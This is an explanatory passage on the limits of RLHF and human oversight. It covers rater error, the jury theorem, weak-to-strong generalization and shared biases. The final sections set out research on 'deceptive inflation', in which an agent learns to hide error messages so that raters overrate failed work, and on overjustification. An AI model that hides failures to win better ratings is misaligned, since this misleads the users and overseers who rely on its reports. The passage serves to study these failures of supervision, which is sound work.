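
OpenAI tried something similar with physicians for HealthBench (2025), its benchmark of answers in health conversations. Physicians wrote the marking criteria for each conversation, and a language model marked answers against them. OpenAI also asked physicians to write answers, and gave some of them its models' answers to start from. Those physicians improved on the answers of models from September 2024 but could not improve on those of models from April 2025. Physicians who worked without a model's help scored lower than the 2024 models.

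The physicians seem to have been able to describe a better answer than they could write, and RLHF depends on that gap. Part of the result has other explanations. Doctors do not normally write long replies to strangers in a chat window, and a list of criteria favours answers that mention many things, which a model can do in seconds. The marks also rest on what physicians think a good answer contains, so they are no more independent of human judgement than the raters' verdicts on summaries. Following up patients who acted on the answers would provide an independent measure, but it would take much longer.

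### When checking is easier than producing

All these experiments rely on the premise that people can judge work better than they can produce it. Some of the clearest examples come from mathematics. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of multiplying two thousand-digit primes. Recovering the primes from the product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed answer takes a split second. Checking is also easier with small numbers. A person looking for the prime factors of 8,051 by trying 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on has to try 23 primes to find one that divides it, but can check the answer 83 × 97 with one multiplication.

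Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, points out that a team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but that checking whether the site works properly takes little time. This is true of what a visitor can see, such as whether an uploaded photo appears, but using the site won't show whether it stores passwords safely.

John Wentworth, in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, argues that people generalize too much from examples like factoring. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and most computer scientists believe that some of these problems are hard to solve. Wentworth objects that this belief only covers problems selected because checking is easy. That checking is easier than solving within that group is not very surprising, and it is not evidence about problems outside the group.

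His counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning one that eventually finishes instead of running forever. This is easy, since a program that prints a single word will do. But no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it halts, so checking answers to this task is impossible in general.

Commenters replied that the post unfairly compares the easiest case of producing with the hardest cases of checking. It is easy to see that the program that prints one word will halt. One commenter compared the situation to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Anyone can make a twelve-inch pile and check it. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take very precise instruments, but the person who asked for it can say, "could you make it taller?"

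A rater can do much the same. If she can't follow an output, she can prefer one that she can, and training will move the policy towards clearer work. This protects her from some mistakes, but it also means rejecting every good output she can't follow, just as the club player rejected the rook sacrifice. The loss is small if a version she could follow would have been nearly as good.

Rejecting unclear work also fails to catch work that looks clear but is wrong. Wentworth thinks checking is hardest when someone is looking for outputs that will fool the checker. Reinforcement learning can produce such outputs without any intent to deceive, because it reinforces whatever the reward model scores highly, including mistakes that raters fail to notice.

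### What a checker needs

Sometimes a checker lacks information more than ability. One commenter gave the example of a number that is the product of exactly two primes. A person can easily make one by multiplying two primes, but someone who receives only the number has to factor it to be sure. If the maker also provides the two primes, the check is quick. Similarly, a mathematician can check a theorem far more easily when it comes with a proof, and a rater has more information for judging a medical answer when it comes with sources.

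Sometimes the information needed to judge a piece of work is hard to obtain. In the discussion under Wentworth (2024), *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a participant describes reading a paper about a protein's role in inflammation after skull surgery. A reader can look for suspicious statistics, but the paper does not contain enough information to establish whether the result is correct. Someone would have to repeat the experiment.

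Waiting for the result can be a poor way to judge work as well. The same discussion describes a product with 100 parts, each made by a different worker, which works only if every part does. If each worker independently gets his part right 99% of the time, the product works only 37% of the time. When it fails, the chance that any particular worker was at fault rises from 1% to just 1.6%, so the failure is almost no help in judging his work. An expert who inspected his part would learn more about it than someone who waited to see whether the product worked.

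Raters can also miss errors because there are too many places to look. Wentworth claims that secure software is easier to write than to verify. A commenter who replied to him attributed most of the difficulty to the attacker's advantage, since an attacker can hide a single hole in a large program, while whoever checks it has to examine all of it. But the commenter thought a security hole was usually easy to confirm once somebody had pointed it out, if only by using it to break in. Jan Leike makes the same point about bugs in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, and it underlies proposals to give raters an AI model that criticises the work they are judging.

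The difficulty of judging work depends greatly on how thorough the check has to be. Wentworth says that reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers are allowed to miss problems. If the penalty for missing one were death, he expects that almost nobody would consider themselves competent to review. A commenter replied that under the same penalty nobody would be competent to write papers either. RLHF can tolerate a fair number of missed problems, as it did with InstructGPT's noisy comparisons. But if one answer in a thousand gives a wrong dose, it can harm the patient who receives it, however good the average answer is.

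### The flaws in a refrigerator

In a later post, Wentworth applies his argument to goods in his house, such as his keyboard, carpet, flip-flops and refrigerator. He expects that careful research into almost any of them would reveal flaws that make his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. He didn't notice these flaws when he bought the product, so the manufacturer had no reason to fix them. He thinks most goods have such flaws, and he expects the same of work that people delegate to AI systems.

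One participant in the discussion reported the opposite experience. When he learned more about popular products, he mostly discovered clever features that he would not have thought of. Nobody had counted how often each experience occurred. Another participant thought the disagreement could be tested, but only by researching many different products in detail, which would take a lot of work.

Even if Wentworth is right about the refrigerator, finding its flaws could still be easier for him than building a better one. Checking can be easier than producing even when a person is bad at both. His examples count mainly against the much stronger claim that checking is easy.

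The two claims matter for different limits. For a model to get past the demonstration limit, its rater only has to judge somewhat better than she can produce. A buyer who knows almost nothing about refrigerators can still choose one far better than anything he could build. The judgement limit depends on how well the rater can check the work. If two refrigerators look the same in the shop but one has a compressor that will fail in four years, the buyer cannot tell that the other is better. A manufacturer that learned only from his choices would never learn to make the better compressor.

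## Random errors and weak supervisors

A rater who makes many mistakes can help train a model that makes fewer, as long as her mistakes are random. If she sometimes picks the worse of two summaries because she is tired, her mistakes will favour short summaries about as often as long ones, and over thousands of comparisons they will mostly cancel out. Random mistakes by different raters also cancel out, so a group can be far more accurate than any of its members.

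### The jury theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how the accuracy of a majority vote depends on the accuracy of the voters. Suppose each juror has the same chance p of reaching the right verdict, and their mistakes are independent. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if p is above one half, the majority is right more often than a single juror, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the jury grows. If p is below one half, the majority is right less often than a single juror, and its accuracy approaches zero as the jury grows.

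Take three raters who are each right 70% of the time. All three are right in 0.7³ = 34.3% of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. The general formula for an odd number n of raters adds up the chances of every winning majority:

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k), for all k greater than n/2

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters out of n. With 11 raters the majority is right about 92% of the time, and with 101 it is right more than 99.99% of the time.

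These figures depend heavily on the raters' errors being independent. Suppose raters are right 80% of the time on four fifths of the cases and only 30% of the time on the rest, perhaps because the wrong answer sounds more convincing there. Each rater is still right 70% of the time overall, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.7. But a majority of 11 now gets 99% of the ordinary cases right and 8% of the misleading ones, or about 81% overall instead of 92%. A panel of 13 does best, also at about 81%. With larger panels, accuracy falls toward 80%, because a very large panel gets almost every ordinary case right and almost every misleading case wrong.

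High agreement between raters does not show that their errors are independent. Two raters from the first group, whose errors are independent, agree 58% of the time. Two from the second group agree 66% of the time, because they tend to be right or wrong on the same cases. A developer who chose the group with higher agreement would get the second, whose majority can never be much more than 80% accurate.

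### A reward model as a panel

RLHF developers rarely take a majority vote among raters on each comparison. In the summarisation study by Stiennon and colleagues, as with InstructGPT, most comparisons were judged by only one rater. But the reward model still combines the raters' judgements, because it is fitted to all their choices.

Suppose 70% of raters would prefer summary A to summary B, and the training data contain many similar pairs. The summaries don't indicate which rater will compare them or who will make a mistake, so the reward model minimises its loss by predicting 70%, the share of raters who prefer A. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that corresponds to a reward 0.85 higher for A.

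Reinforcement learning then turns this moderate preference into a strong one. If the starting model writes A and B equally often, the best policy favors A with odds of (0.7/0.3)^(1/β), where β is the weight on the KL penalty. With β = 1, the policy writes A 70% of the time, as often as a rater would choose it. With β = 0.5 it writes A 84% of the time, and with β = 0.1 more than 99.9% of the time. If A is better, a policy trained with β below 1 makes the right choice more reliably than any of the raters who trained it.

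By the same arithmetic, when most raters make a mistake, the policy makes it even more often, as happened when club players judged the rook sacrifice. On the misleading cases, where only 30% of raters choose correctly, a policy trained with β = 0.1 would choose correctly about once in 5,000 tries.

Stiennon and colleagues collected some evidence on how much a majority vote among raters would help. Two raters agreed with each other 72% of the time on the training comparisons. On comparisons that at least three raters had judged, a single rater agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and a majority of three agreed with them 77% of the time.

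This is close to what the jury theorem predicts. If every comparison were equally hard and all errors were independent, 72% agreement between two raters would mean that each was right about 83% of the time. A majority of three would be right 92% of the time and would agree 78% of the time with a researcher as accurate as a single rater. But the figures would look the same if raters and researchers shared a weakness.

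On one set of summaries, the larger reward model agreed with the researchers 78% of the time, the same as a single rater, but a panel of at least three raters agreed with them 84% of the time. Doubling the number of training comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by only about 1.8.

The researchers also tried cleaning the data, but this mostly made the reward model less accurate. Low-confidence judgements were less useful than confident ones but still worth keeping, and removing the raters who agreed least with others did not help. The jury theorem may explain this, since many raters who are right only 60% of the time can still add useful information if their errors are independent.

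### Outplaying the players it copied

Averaging can make even a model that only imitates better than the people it imitates, provided there are many of them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained models on chess games by weak players, and some of the models played better than every player in their training data.

Zhang and colleagues started with about a billion games played on Lichess, a chess website, between January and October 2023. They made three datasets, limited to players rated up to 1,000, 1,300 and 1,500, and trained a small language model of 50 million parameters on each. The models learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without being given the board, the rules or the players' ratings. To measure the models' strength, the researchers had each one play 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess engine, at three of its weaker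 settings. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

The models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached around 1,500 (elsewhere the paper puts the first nearer 1,450). Under the Elo formula, a player rated 1,500 can expect about 95 points from 100 games against one rated 1,000. The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass the players it was trained on.

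The improvement depended on how the models chose their moves. A language model gives each possible continuation a probability, and a setting called temperature controls how it samples from them. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move as often as it predicts a player would. A lower temperature τ raises every probability to the power 1/τ and rescales them to sum to one, which makes likely moves more likely.

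Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a position, and the rest are split evenly among ten different mistakes, with 6% making each one. At a temperature of 1, a model that has learned these frequencies plays the best move 40% of the time. At 0.5 it plays it 82% of the time, and at 0.001, the lowest setting in the study, practically always. This is because more players chose the best move than any single mistake, even though most players missed it. If 45% had found the best move and the other 55% had all made the same mistake, the model would practically always make that mistake at 0.001.

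Zhang and colleagues prove that low temperature is necessary for the model to outperform the best player in their idealised setting, where each player is equally likely to supply the move in any position. At a temperature of 1, the model's expected result is the average of the players' expected results, which cannot be higher than the best player's.

Most of the improvement came from a few positions. For the model trained on the weakest players, the lowest temperature raised its Stockfish-estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players mostly make reasonable moves, and that different players blunder in different places.

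Zhang and colleagues suspect that the third model failed because stronger players' mistakes are less varied. They suggest that a player rated 1,000 plays like one rated 1,500 who makes random mistakes, but that the same is not true of players rated 1,500 and 2,000. In positions that came up often enough to compare, the weakest group did choose the most varied moves and the 1,500 group the least. But most of these were opening positions, because most positions in the middle of a game occur only once. A model this small, playing without a board, may also be unable to get much beyond 1,500, since the two models trained on weaker players stopped there too.

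This result contradicts the demonstration limit, but only modestly. The best human players are rated about 1,300 points higher than the models, and Zhang and colleagues say they have no evidence that a model found solutions that a human expert could not. The models played moves that at least some weak players already knew, and played them more consistently.

### Experts who know different things

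Chess players' mistakes are hard to control, so Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used simulated experts and invented facts in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They kept the structure of a real database but replaced the names with fictional ones, so that GPT-2, the model they trained, could not have seen the facts before. Each expert knew 20% of the facts and believed a random false version of each of the others. After training on text from 100 such experts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of 0, but close to 20% at a temperature of 1.

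About 20 of the 100 experts gave the right answer to each question, while the other 80 gave many different wrong ones. But people who don't know something often make the same wrong guess, and Abreu and colleagues point out that voting is then unreliable. A model can still surpass all its sources if people write more about what they know. Lawyers comment on legal questions more often than other people, so answers in text about law are correct more often than answers from a random sample of people would be.

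To test this, the researchers gave the experts different areas of knowledge and varied how closely they kept to those areas. In some runs each expert knew 10% of the facts, and in others only 1%. With enough experts who mostly wrote about what they knew, the model could still become highly accurate.

Raters don't choose their subjects this way. If a developer sends a question about contract law to randomly chosen raters, those guessing will outnumber the few who know the answer, and the reward model will learn the popular guess. Sending legal questions to lawyers would restore the advantage, but someone first has to identify which questions need a lawyer.

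Abreu and colleagues describe how a model can also surpass its sources by combining what they know. One person may know which town a composer was born in, and another may know which country the town is in. A model that learns both facts may be able to name the composer's country of birth, even if neither person could.

### A weak supervisor and a strong student

A single weak supervisor can also train a model that surpasses it, even if the supervisor's mistakes are not random. In OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used small models to supervise large ones, as a stand-in for people supervising models more capable than themselves.

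The researchers first trained a small model on correct answers, then used it to label new examples, which it did with some mistakes. They trained a large pretrained model, the student, on these labels without showing it the correct ones. In a separate run, they trained the same large model on correct labels and treated the resulting accuracy as the ceiling for the student.

The main measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

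PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, then PGR is (72 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.6. PGR is 0 if the student is only as accurate as its supervisor, and 1 if it matches the ceiling model, which is trained on correct labels.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. They tested the models on 22 sets of language questions with two possible answers each, covering subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment in text. They also used chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best first move, and reward modelling, with OpenAI's comparison data for ChatGPT. The students beat their supervisors in almost every case, but by very different amounts.

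| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | Effect of a larger student | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students | Recovered more | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, and over 40% for some pairs of similar size | Recovered less | Training a series of models, each somewhat larger than the last |
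| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, and almost never over 20% | Little improvement | Extra training on the chatbot responses, without the preferences |

The weakest results were for reward modelling, the task that matters most for RLHF. Extra training on the text of the responses recovered another 10 to 20 percentage points of the gap, but most of it remained. Burns and colleagues do not know why this task was so much harder than the language questions. The "correct" labels were also people's preferences, so even a PGR of 1 would only mean that the student had learned to predict those preferences as well as it could. The researchers did not train a policy against these reward models, so the study does not show how well they would hold up in the last stage of RLHF.

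### Teaching an ability and bringing one out

Burns and colleagues think the student models did well because they already had much of the knowledge they needed, so the weak labels only had to indicate which task to do.

Suppose a beginner in French marks a list of translations as good or bad and gets 70% of them right. A fluent speaker who looks at the marks can soon tell that the beginner was judging accuracy, and can then mark new translations better than the beginner. Someone who speaks no French has only the marks to learn from, so if the beginner consistently confuses two words, this person will learn to confuse them too. The beginner only had to bring out an ability the fluent speaker already had, but would have to teach the other person from scratch.

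The chess models that Zhang and colleagues trained on weak players' games also became better than those players, because the players' mistakes differed. When a model already has the ability being taught, labels can be useful even if their mistakes are consistent, because the model can use what it already knows to counter them.

Several of the experiments by Burns and colleagues support their explanation. On seven of the language tasks, they gave the models five correctly labelled examples in the prompt instead of training them. For the largest models, this often worked about as well as training on the full set of correct labels. Five examples cannot teach a model much science or ethics, so the largest models must already have had most of the knowledge.

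The researchers also used a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of a model's internal values. A probe trained on correct labels was right 72% of the time on the original model and 78% of the time on a model that had first been trained on weak labels, compared with 82% for a model trained fully on correct labels. So training on a weak supervisor's answers, including its mistakes, had made the correct answers easier to find in the network.

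The language results may be too optimistic, because the models' pretraining text probably included similar questions and good answers. A separate experiment with images avoids this problem, because the student had learned from pictures without labels. Its supervisor, an older image model called AlexNet, was right 56.6% of the time. The student reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, which is a PGR of about 0.42.

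The explanation implies a different limit on the student. A weak supervisor can only bring out what the student has already learned, so it cannot help with a problem that neither of them knows how to solve. In another experiment, Burns and colleagues trained models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles only. The models improved on puzzles somewhat harder than those they had trained on, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than before, and sometimes slightly worse. (Whether reinforcement learning can add abilities that the pretrained model lacks is a separate question.)

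*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) develops the same idea mathematically, calling it eliciting features from latent knowledge. Its weak supervisor is a small network that has learned just one of several tasks, from noisy examples. Real language models are much harder to analyse, so such work can show how a weak supervisor might bring out knowledge, but not how often this happens in practice.

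### When the student copies the mistakes

In the basic training procedure, the student gets the lowest loss by predicting exactly the labels its supervisor would give, including the mistakes. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that with unlimited data, a student trained this way should imitate its supervisor perfectly, giving a PGR of zero.

They found signs of this in their experiments. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. On the language questions, stopping at peak accuracy would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap, but finding the peak required the correct answers. Students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which is only possible if they made some of the same mistakes.

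How much a student copies its supervisor's mistakes depends on what kind of mistakes they are. One experiment compared two sets of labels with the same accuracy. In the first set, the researchers had changed correct labels at random. The student could not predict these errors, so it largely ignored them and became much more accurate than its labels. The second set came from a supervisor that used only some of the information available to the student. The student could easily reproduce this supervisor's mistakes, so it did, and it ended up hardly more accurate than the supervisor.

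They then made copying as easy as possible by adding a sentence with the supervisor's opinion to each question. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002.

This is a serious problem for the comparison with people. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they may be much better at predicting a person's mistakes than a large model is at predicting a small model's. Many human mistakes are also easy to predict from the output. If raters tend to prefer longer answers, a reward model can learn that preference from length alone. Burns and colleagues expect that future models could learn to give the answer a person would give, even when the models are able to give a better one.

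However, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to copy them. It is hard to know whether this would hold for human mistakes, since the students had not been pretrained on text by small models as they had been on text by people.

The most successful remedy was to reward the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor's. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical PGR on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%, and the student copied fewer mistakes. The method relies on the student being right when it disagrees. It made little difference on some tasks and lowered performance on others, especially when the supervisor and student were close in size. When the researchers put the supervisor's opinion in the question, the method raised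 the average PGR to only about 5%.

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trains a classifier to estimate which questions the student can already answer. After training on one set of science questions, the classifier also worked to some degree on reading comprehension, common sense and mathematics. To help supervise models on tasks that people cannot check, it would need to work on new subjects, and partial success on existing test questions is only weak evidence that it would.

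### More labels or fewer

Later theoretical work has tried to establish when weak labels help the student and when they hold it back. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds that the main limits are the quality of the supervisor and the training objective. The supervisor should be accurate on new examples and well calibrated, so that when it is 70% confident, it is right about 70% of the time. The student should not train for too long, or it will start to fit the supervisor's mistakes. For some tasks, and under certain assumptions, the student can improve on its supervisor by at least the amount by which the two disagree.

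Too few labels can also be a problem. In an artificial task in *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), a student trained on 75 weakly labelled examples memorised all of them, including the mistakes, and did about as well as its supervisor on new examples. With 2,000 examples, it did better than the supervisor. This seems to conflict with the prediction that unlimited data would leave the student no better than its supervisor. The results probably differ because some mistakes are easier for a student to learn than others. More examples help it ignore mistakes that follow no pattern it can learn, but they also give it more opportunity to learn any pattern in the mistakes.

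A student that surpasses its supervisor may still never become fully accurate. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) analyses a setting in which both the student's original training data and the weak supervisor's labels contain consistent errors. A mixture of the two generally still contains consistent errors, so the student does not approach the correct answer however many examples it sees. The paper proposes a training method that would do better in theory, but describes it as impractical.

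## Errors that raters share

If every rater overlooks the same gap in a proof, adding more raters will not reveal it, and the reward model will learn the same error. The judgement limit, the claim that a model cannot improve in ways its supervisor cannot recognise, depends on such shared errors.

### Two proofs that look alike

Suppose a model writes two proofs of the same theorem. One is sound, and the other has a gap in a step that none of the raters knows enough to check. Raters find both equally convincing, so each proof wins half of the comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives both the same reward. More raters with the same training would give a more precise estimate of the 50% win rate but wouldn't change it.

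In general, suppose that for two outputs x and y, every possible rating s has the same probability:

P(s | x) = P(s | y)

Raters would produce the same data if y were the better output instead of x. So a learner can't identify the better output from the ratings alone, however many there are and however it uses them.

If raters score a sound proof and a flawed one equally, the tie does not by itself make the model worse, so a model that wrote the sound proof nine times in ten before training would still do so afterwards.

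Now suppose raters also prefer confident writing. The sound proof describes one case as awkward and takes a page to handle it, while the flawed proof covers the same case with the word "clearly". Raters can't check the step, so they judge by tone and prefer the flawed proof 65% of the time, which gives it a reward advantage of 0.62. With a KL penalty of β = 0.5, the best policy writes the flawed proof 28% of the time instead of 10%. With β = 0.1, it does so 98% of the time.

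A bias like this need not make the reward model fit the data poorly. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that if the bias only adds a fixed bonus to each output for its style, the Bradley–Terry formula can fit the raters' choices perfectly. The fitted reward is then real quality plus the style bonus, and the two can't be separated using the fit.

### Small differences and hidden ones

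Raters may split evenly because two outputs are about equally good, or because one is much better in a way that takes effort to notice. Xing writes the log-odds of a rater's choice, which the Bradley–Terry formula treats as the reward gap, as

log-odds = d + a × Δ

Here Δ is the difference in quality that a rater would find after careful thought, a is how much attention the rater gives the comparison, and d is any default preference, such as one for the longer answer. With no default preference (d = 0), a quality difference of 0.1 at full attention (a = 1) gives a log-odds of 0.1, and so does a difference of 2 at a = 0.05. In both cases, raters choose the better output 52.5% of the time, and the reward model gives the two outputs nearly equal scores.

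More labels help as long as raters still give some attention and have no default. When the signal is weak, the minimum number of labels needed to learn which output is better grows with 1/(aΔ)², so a tenth of the attention requires about a hundred times as many labels. At zero attention, the two proofs are tied again and more labels don't help.

Uneven attention can even produce a wrong ranking from choices that are mostly right. In one of Xing's examples, outputs A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C, perhaps because C's faults are obvious next to B. The majority is right about every pair, but the reward model has to give each output a single score, and B's large win over C raises B's score above A's.

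Xing looked for this kind of inconsistency in about 15,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from language models. Giving each model a single score could not fully explain the votes, but the misfit was small and could also have come from combining different people and prompts. So this is weak evidence that uneven attention distorts rankings substantially in practice.

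### Underrating good work and overrating bad work

When raters share an error, overvaluing a bad output is usually more dangerous than undervaluing a good one. Suppose a theorem has 100 equally good proofs, and raters undervalue 99 of them because the method is unfamiliar. They rate the remaining one correctly, so it ranks highest, and the model loses nothing by learning it. But if raters overvalue a flawed proof enough to rank it above that one, training moves the model towards the flawed proof.

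If raters sometimes undervalue outputs but never overvalue them, the top-rated output is at least as good as the best one they rate correctly, because its real value can't be lower than its rating and no other output is rated higher. Undervaluing therefore does harm mainly when it affects every output of the best kind, as when the club player rejected the rook sacrifice. But if raters overvalue some outputs, the top-rated one could be worse than what the model wrote before training.

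### A proof of an error floor

In *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck*, Rodriguez Dominguez (2026) makes the broadest formal claim about shared errors. He argues that any learner that depends on human signals has a permanent error floor, which he calls the Human-Bounded Intelligence limit. His main theorem states that, even with unlimited data, the trained model's error against the truth exceeds that of the best possible model by at least some positive number γ.

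The theorem has three main assumptions: all information about the truth reaches the learner through people, training finds a model that best fits the human signals, and every such model is worse than the truly best model by at least γ. The second and third assumptions immediately imply that the trained model is worse by at least γ. This conclusion nearly restates the third assumption, and the proof never uses the assumption that all information comes from people.

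To apply the theorem to a real task, someone would first have to show that the model with the best human ratings isn't actually the best model, which is the point in dispute. Random errors often wouldn't make the two models differ. If raters' scores are right on average and training minimises squared error, the best prediction of a score is the true value. Yet Rodriguez Dominguez counts random noise as one of three sources of the floor, along with distorted preferences and the limits of what people can express in language.

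The floor is also a distance from the best possible model, so, as in the X-ray example, it does not limit a model to human level.

Another of his theorems is closer to the argument about the two proofs. If people would give the same signals whichever of two possibilities is true, and one possibility has probability p, then any learner that has to guess between them will be wrong at least min(p, 1 − p) of the time. For example, if 70% of the proofs that look convincing to raters are sound, a learner can do no better than call them all sound, which is wrong for 30% of them. This floor applies only to a learner with no other way to tell the proofs apart.

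His seventh theorem, which deals with RLHF directly, is false as stated. It treats the raters' score as true value plus a bias, and claims that whenever the bias is not the same for every policy, the policy with the best score is worse than the truly best policy. Take three outputs:

| Output | True value | Rating bias | Raters' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 4 |

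The bias is not constant, but C is the best output by either measure, so training on the raters' scores loses nothing. The proof goes wrong when it extends a claim about the two best policies to all policies. The bias does harm only if it changes which output ranks first, a condition that Silver and Sutton's argument also needed. If raters overvalued B by 2 and judged the others correctly, B would score 4 and beat C.

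The experiments don't support the claim. Rodriguez Dominguez trained three small reward models on 1,000 human comparisons and tested them on 300 others. The models predicted people's choices correctly 40% to 44% of the time, and adding scores from a language model raised this to between 44% and 47%. Random guessing would have given 50%, so the low accuracy probably had a cause other than a limit on human knowledge. With 16,000 comparisons instead of 2,000, the models trained on human data alone improved by 6 to 11 percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with a floor on their error. In a test on school mathematics problems, the added signal was whether the answer was correct, so perfect accuracy was guaranteed.

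### Bias in some of the cases

Raters may be biased on only some questions. Gaikwad's working paper *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) analyses a learner for which a fraction α of cases are "hard". The learner is in one of two worlds, which differ only in the rewards for actions in the hard cases. In those cases, raters choose the truly better action with probability ½ + ε in one world and ½ − ε in the other. In all other cases the labels are random, with even odds, so they don't help the learner tell which world it is in.

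Let γ now be the average loss from acting as if in the wrong world. Gaikwad derives that after n labels, any learner's expected loss in at least one of the worlds is no less than

(γ/4) × e^(−nακ), where κ = 4ε × atanh(2ε)

If 5% of cases are hard and ε is 0.1, the minimum loss is 17% of γ after 100 labels and 0.4% after 1,000. This minimum shrinks towards zero as labels accumulate, so the formula describes the effect of having too few labels rather than a permanent limit, despite the paper's subtitle, *Why the Gap Always Wins*.

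Gaikwad then gives the learner a "calibration oracle", which flags hard cases. The learner takes a majority vote over the labels on flagged cases. With the same numbers, it can reduce its expected loss to 1% of γ with about 230 labels on hard cases, which it would find by searching about 4,600 cases. The flag could save a lot of labelling, but the analysis does not show that a learner needs it, because the minimum loss without the flag also falls to 1% of γ at about 800 labels.

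A more basic problem is that the analysis gives the learner information about whether a rater chose the better action, while a real learner receives only the rater's choice. Suppose the hard cases are choices between treatments A and B, and 60% of doctors choose A. The labels are the same in a world where A is better and 60% of doctors are right as in a world where B is better and only 40% are right. Gaikwad's proposed simulation has this form, because the better action in hard cases differs between its two worlds.

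In that situation, neither more labels nor the flag would help. The flag marks cases where raters might be wrong but doesn't show whether they are. The learner needs the correct answers to some of the hard cases. If researchers followed up a sample of patients and found that B worked better, those results would train the learner to go against the majority in similar cases.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

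An expert who reasons perfectly can still be wrong about work she sees only in part. Raters increasingly face this problem, because language models now search the web, run programs and edit files, and a rater may see only a summary of what they did. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what RLHF rewards in this case. They model a rater who sees some evidence, forms a belief about what probably happened, and rates the agent's work by its expected value under that belief.

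Let G be the real value of what the agent did and G_obs the value that the rater estimates. The two possible errors are:

- Overestimation error: max(0, G_obs − G)
- Underestimation error: max(0, G − G_obs)

RLHF trains the agent to raise G_obs. The agent can do this by improving its work, by making the rater overestimate the work more, or by making the rater underestimate it less.

Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when a policy causes more overestimation, on average, than the truly best policy and also looks better to the rater. In their example, an agent has to install some software and can add a short command that hides error messages. Suppose a visible failure is worth −5 and a hidden failure is worth −6, because the user doesn't know to fix it. When the log is empty, the rater thinks there is an 80% chance that the agent never tried the installation, which is worth 0,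 and a 20% chance that it hid a failure, so she rates the log at −1.2. The agent therefore gets a better rating for hiding the failure than for showing it, although hiding it is worse. A more suspicious rater, who thought a hidden failure 90% likely, would rate the empty log at −5.4, and the agent would get a better rating for showing the failure.

Overjustification occurs when raters underestimate a policy less than they underestimate the truly best policy, but its work is less valuable. For example, suppose an agent installs a package, and a successful installation prints nothing. This is worth 5, but the rater thinks there is only an even chance that the agent did it, so she rates the silence at 2.5. The agent can also print a long log that proves the installation worked, but the log is tedious to read and lowers the value to 4. The agent learns to print the log because the rater gives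 that version a 4.

The main theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees, and that training reaches the policy with the highest G_obs. If the trained policy is not truly the best, and the truly best policy does not have the highest G_obs, the trained policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. "Deceptive" does not imply that the agent intends to mislead. Scott Emmons, one of the researchers, explained in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (Filan, 2024) that the definition covers behaviour an agent finds by trial and error, whether or not it reasons about the rater's beliefs.

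Emmons sees overjustification as a drawback of being cautious rather than a new danger. He also takes it as evidence that RLHF also gives an agent an incentive to tell people what it has done well. The long log wastes the user's time, but it contains true information.

Lang and colleagues show that if a rater knew exactly how the agent behaved and reasoned perfectly, her ratings would be right on average even if she saw nothing. But she rates the agent during training, which changes its behaviour in response to her ratings, so her expectations would have to match the agent they help to produce. Filan points out in the interview that the agent may learn to deceive her if she expects honesty, and to overjustify itself if she expects deception.

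A developer who knew what the rater saw and believed could only partly correct for the rater's errors. Suppose a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent switched off error messages, and the rater considers the two equally likely. If she rates this outcome at 3, her rating shows only that the two versions average 3 in value. Both might be worth 3, or one might be worth 10 and the other −4. Lang and colleagues tested such a correction with a simulated rater in four small examples. Ordinary RLHF found the best policy in none of them. The corrected method found it in three, but the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck because the ratings were not enough to identify the best policy.

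### Raters' beliefs about the agent

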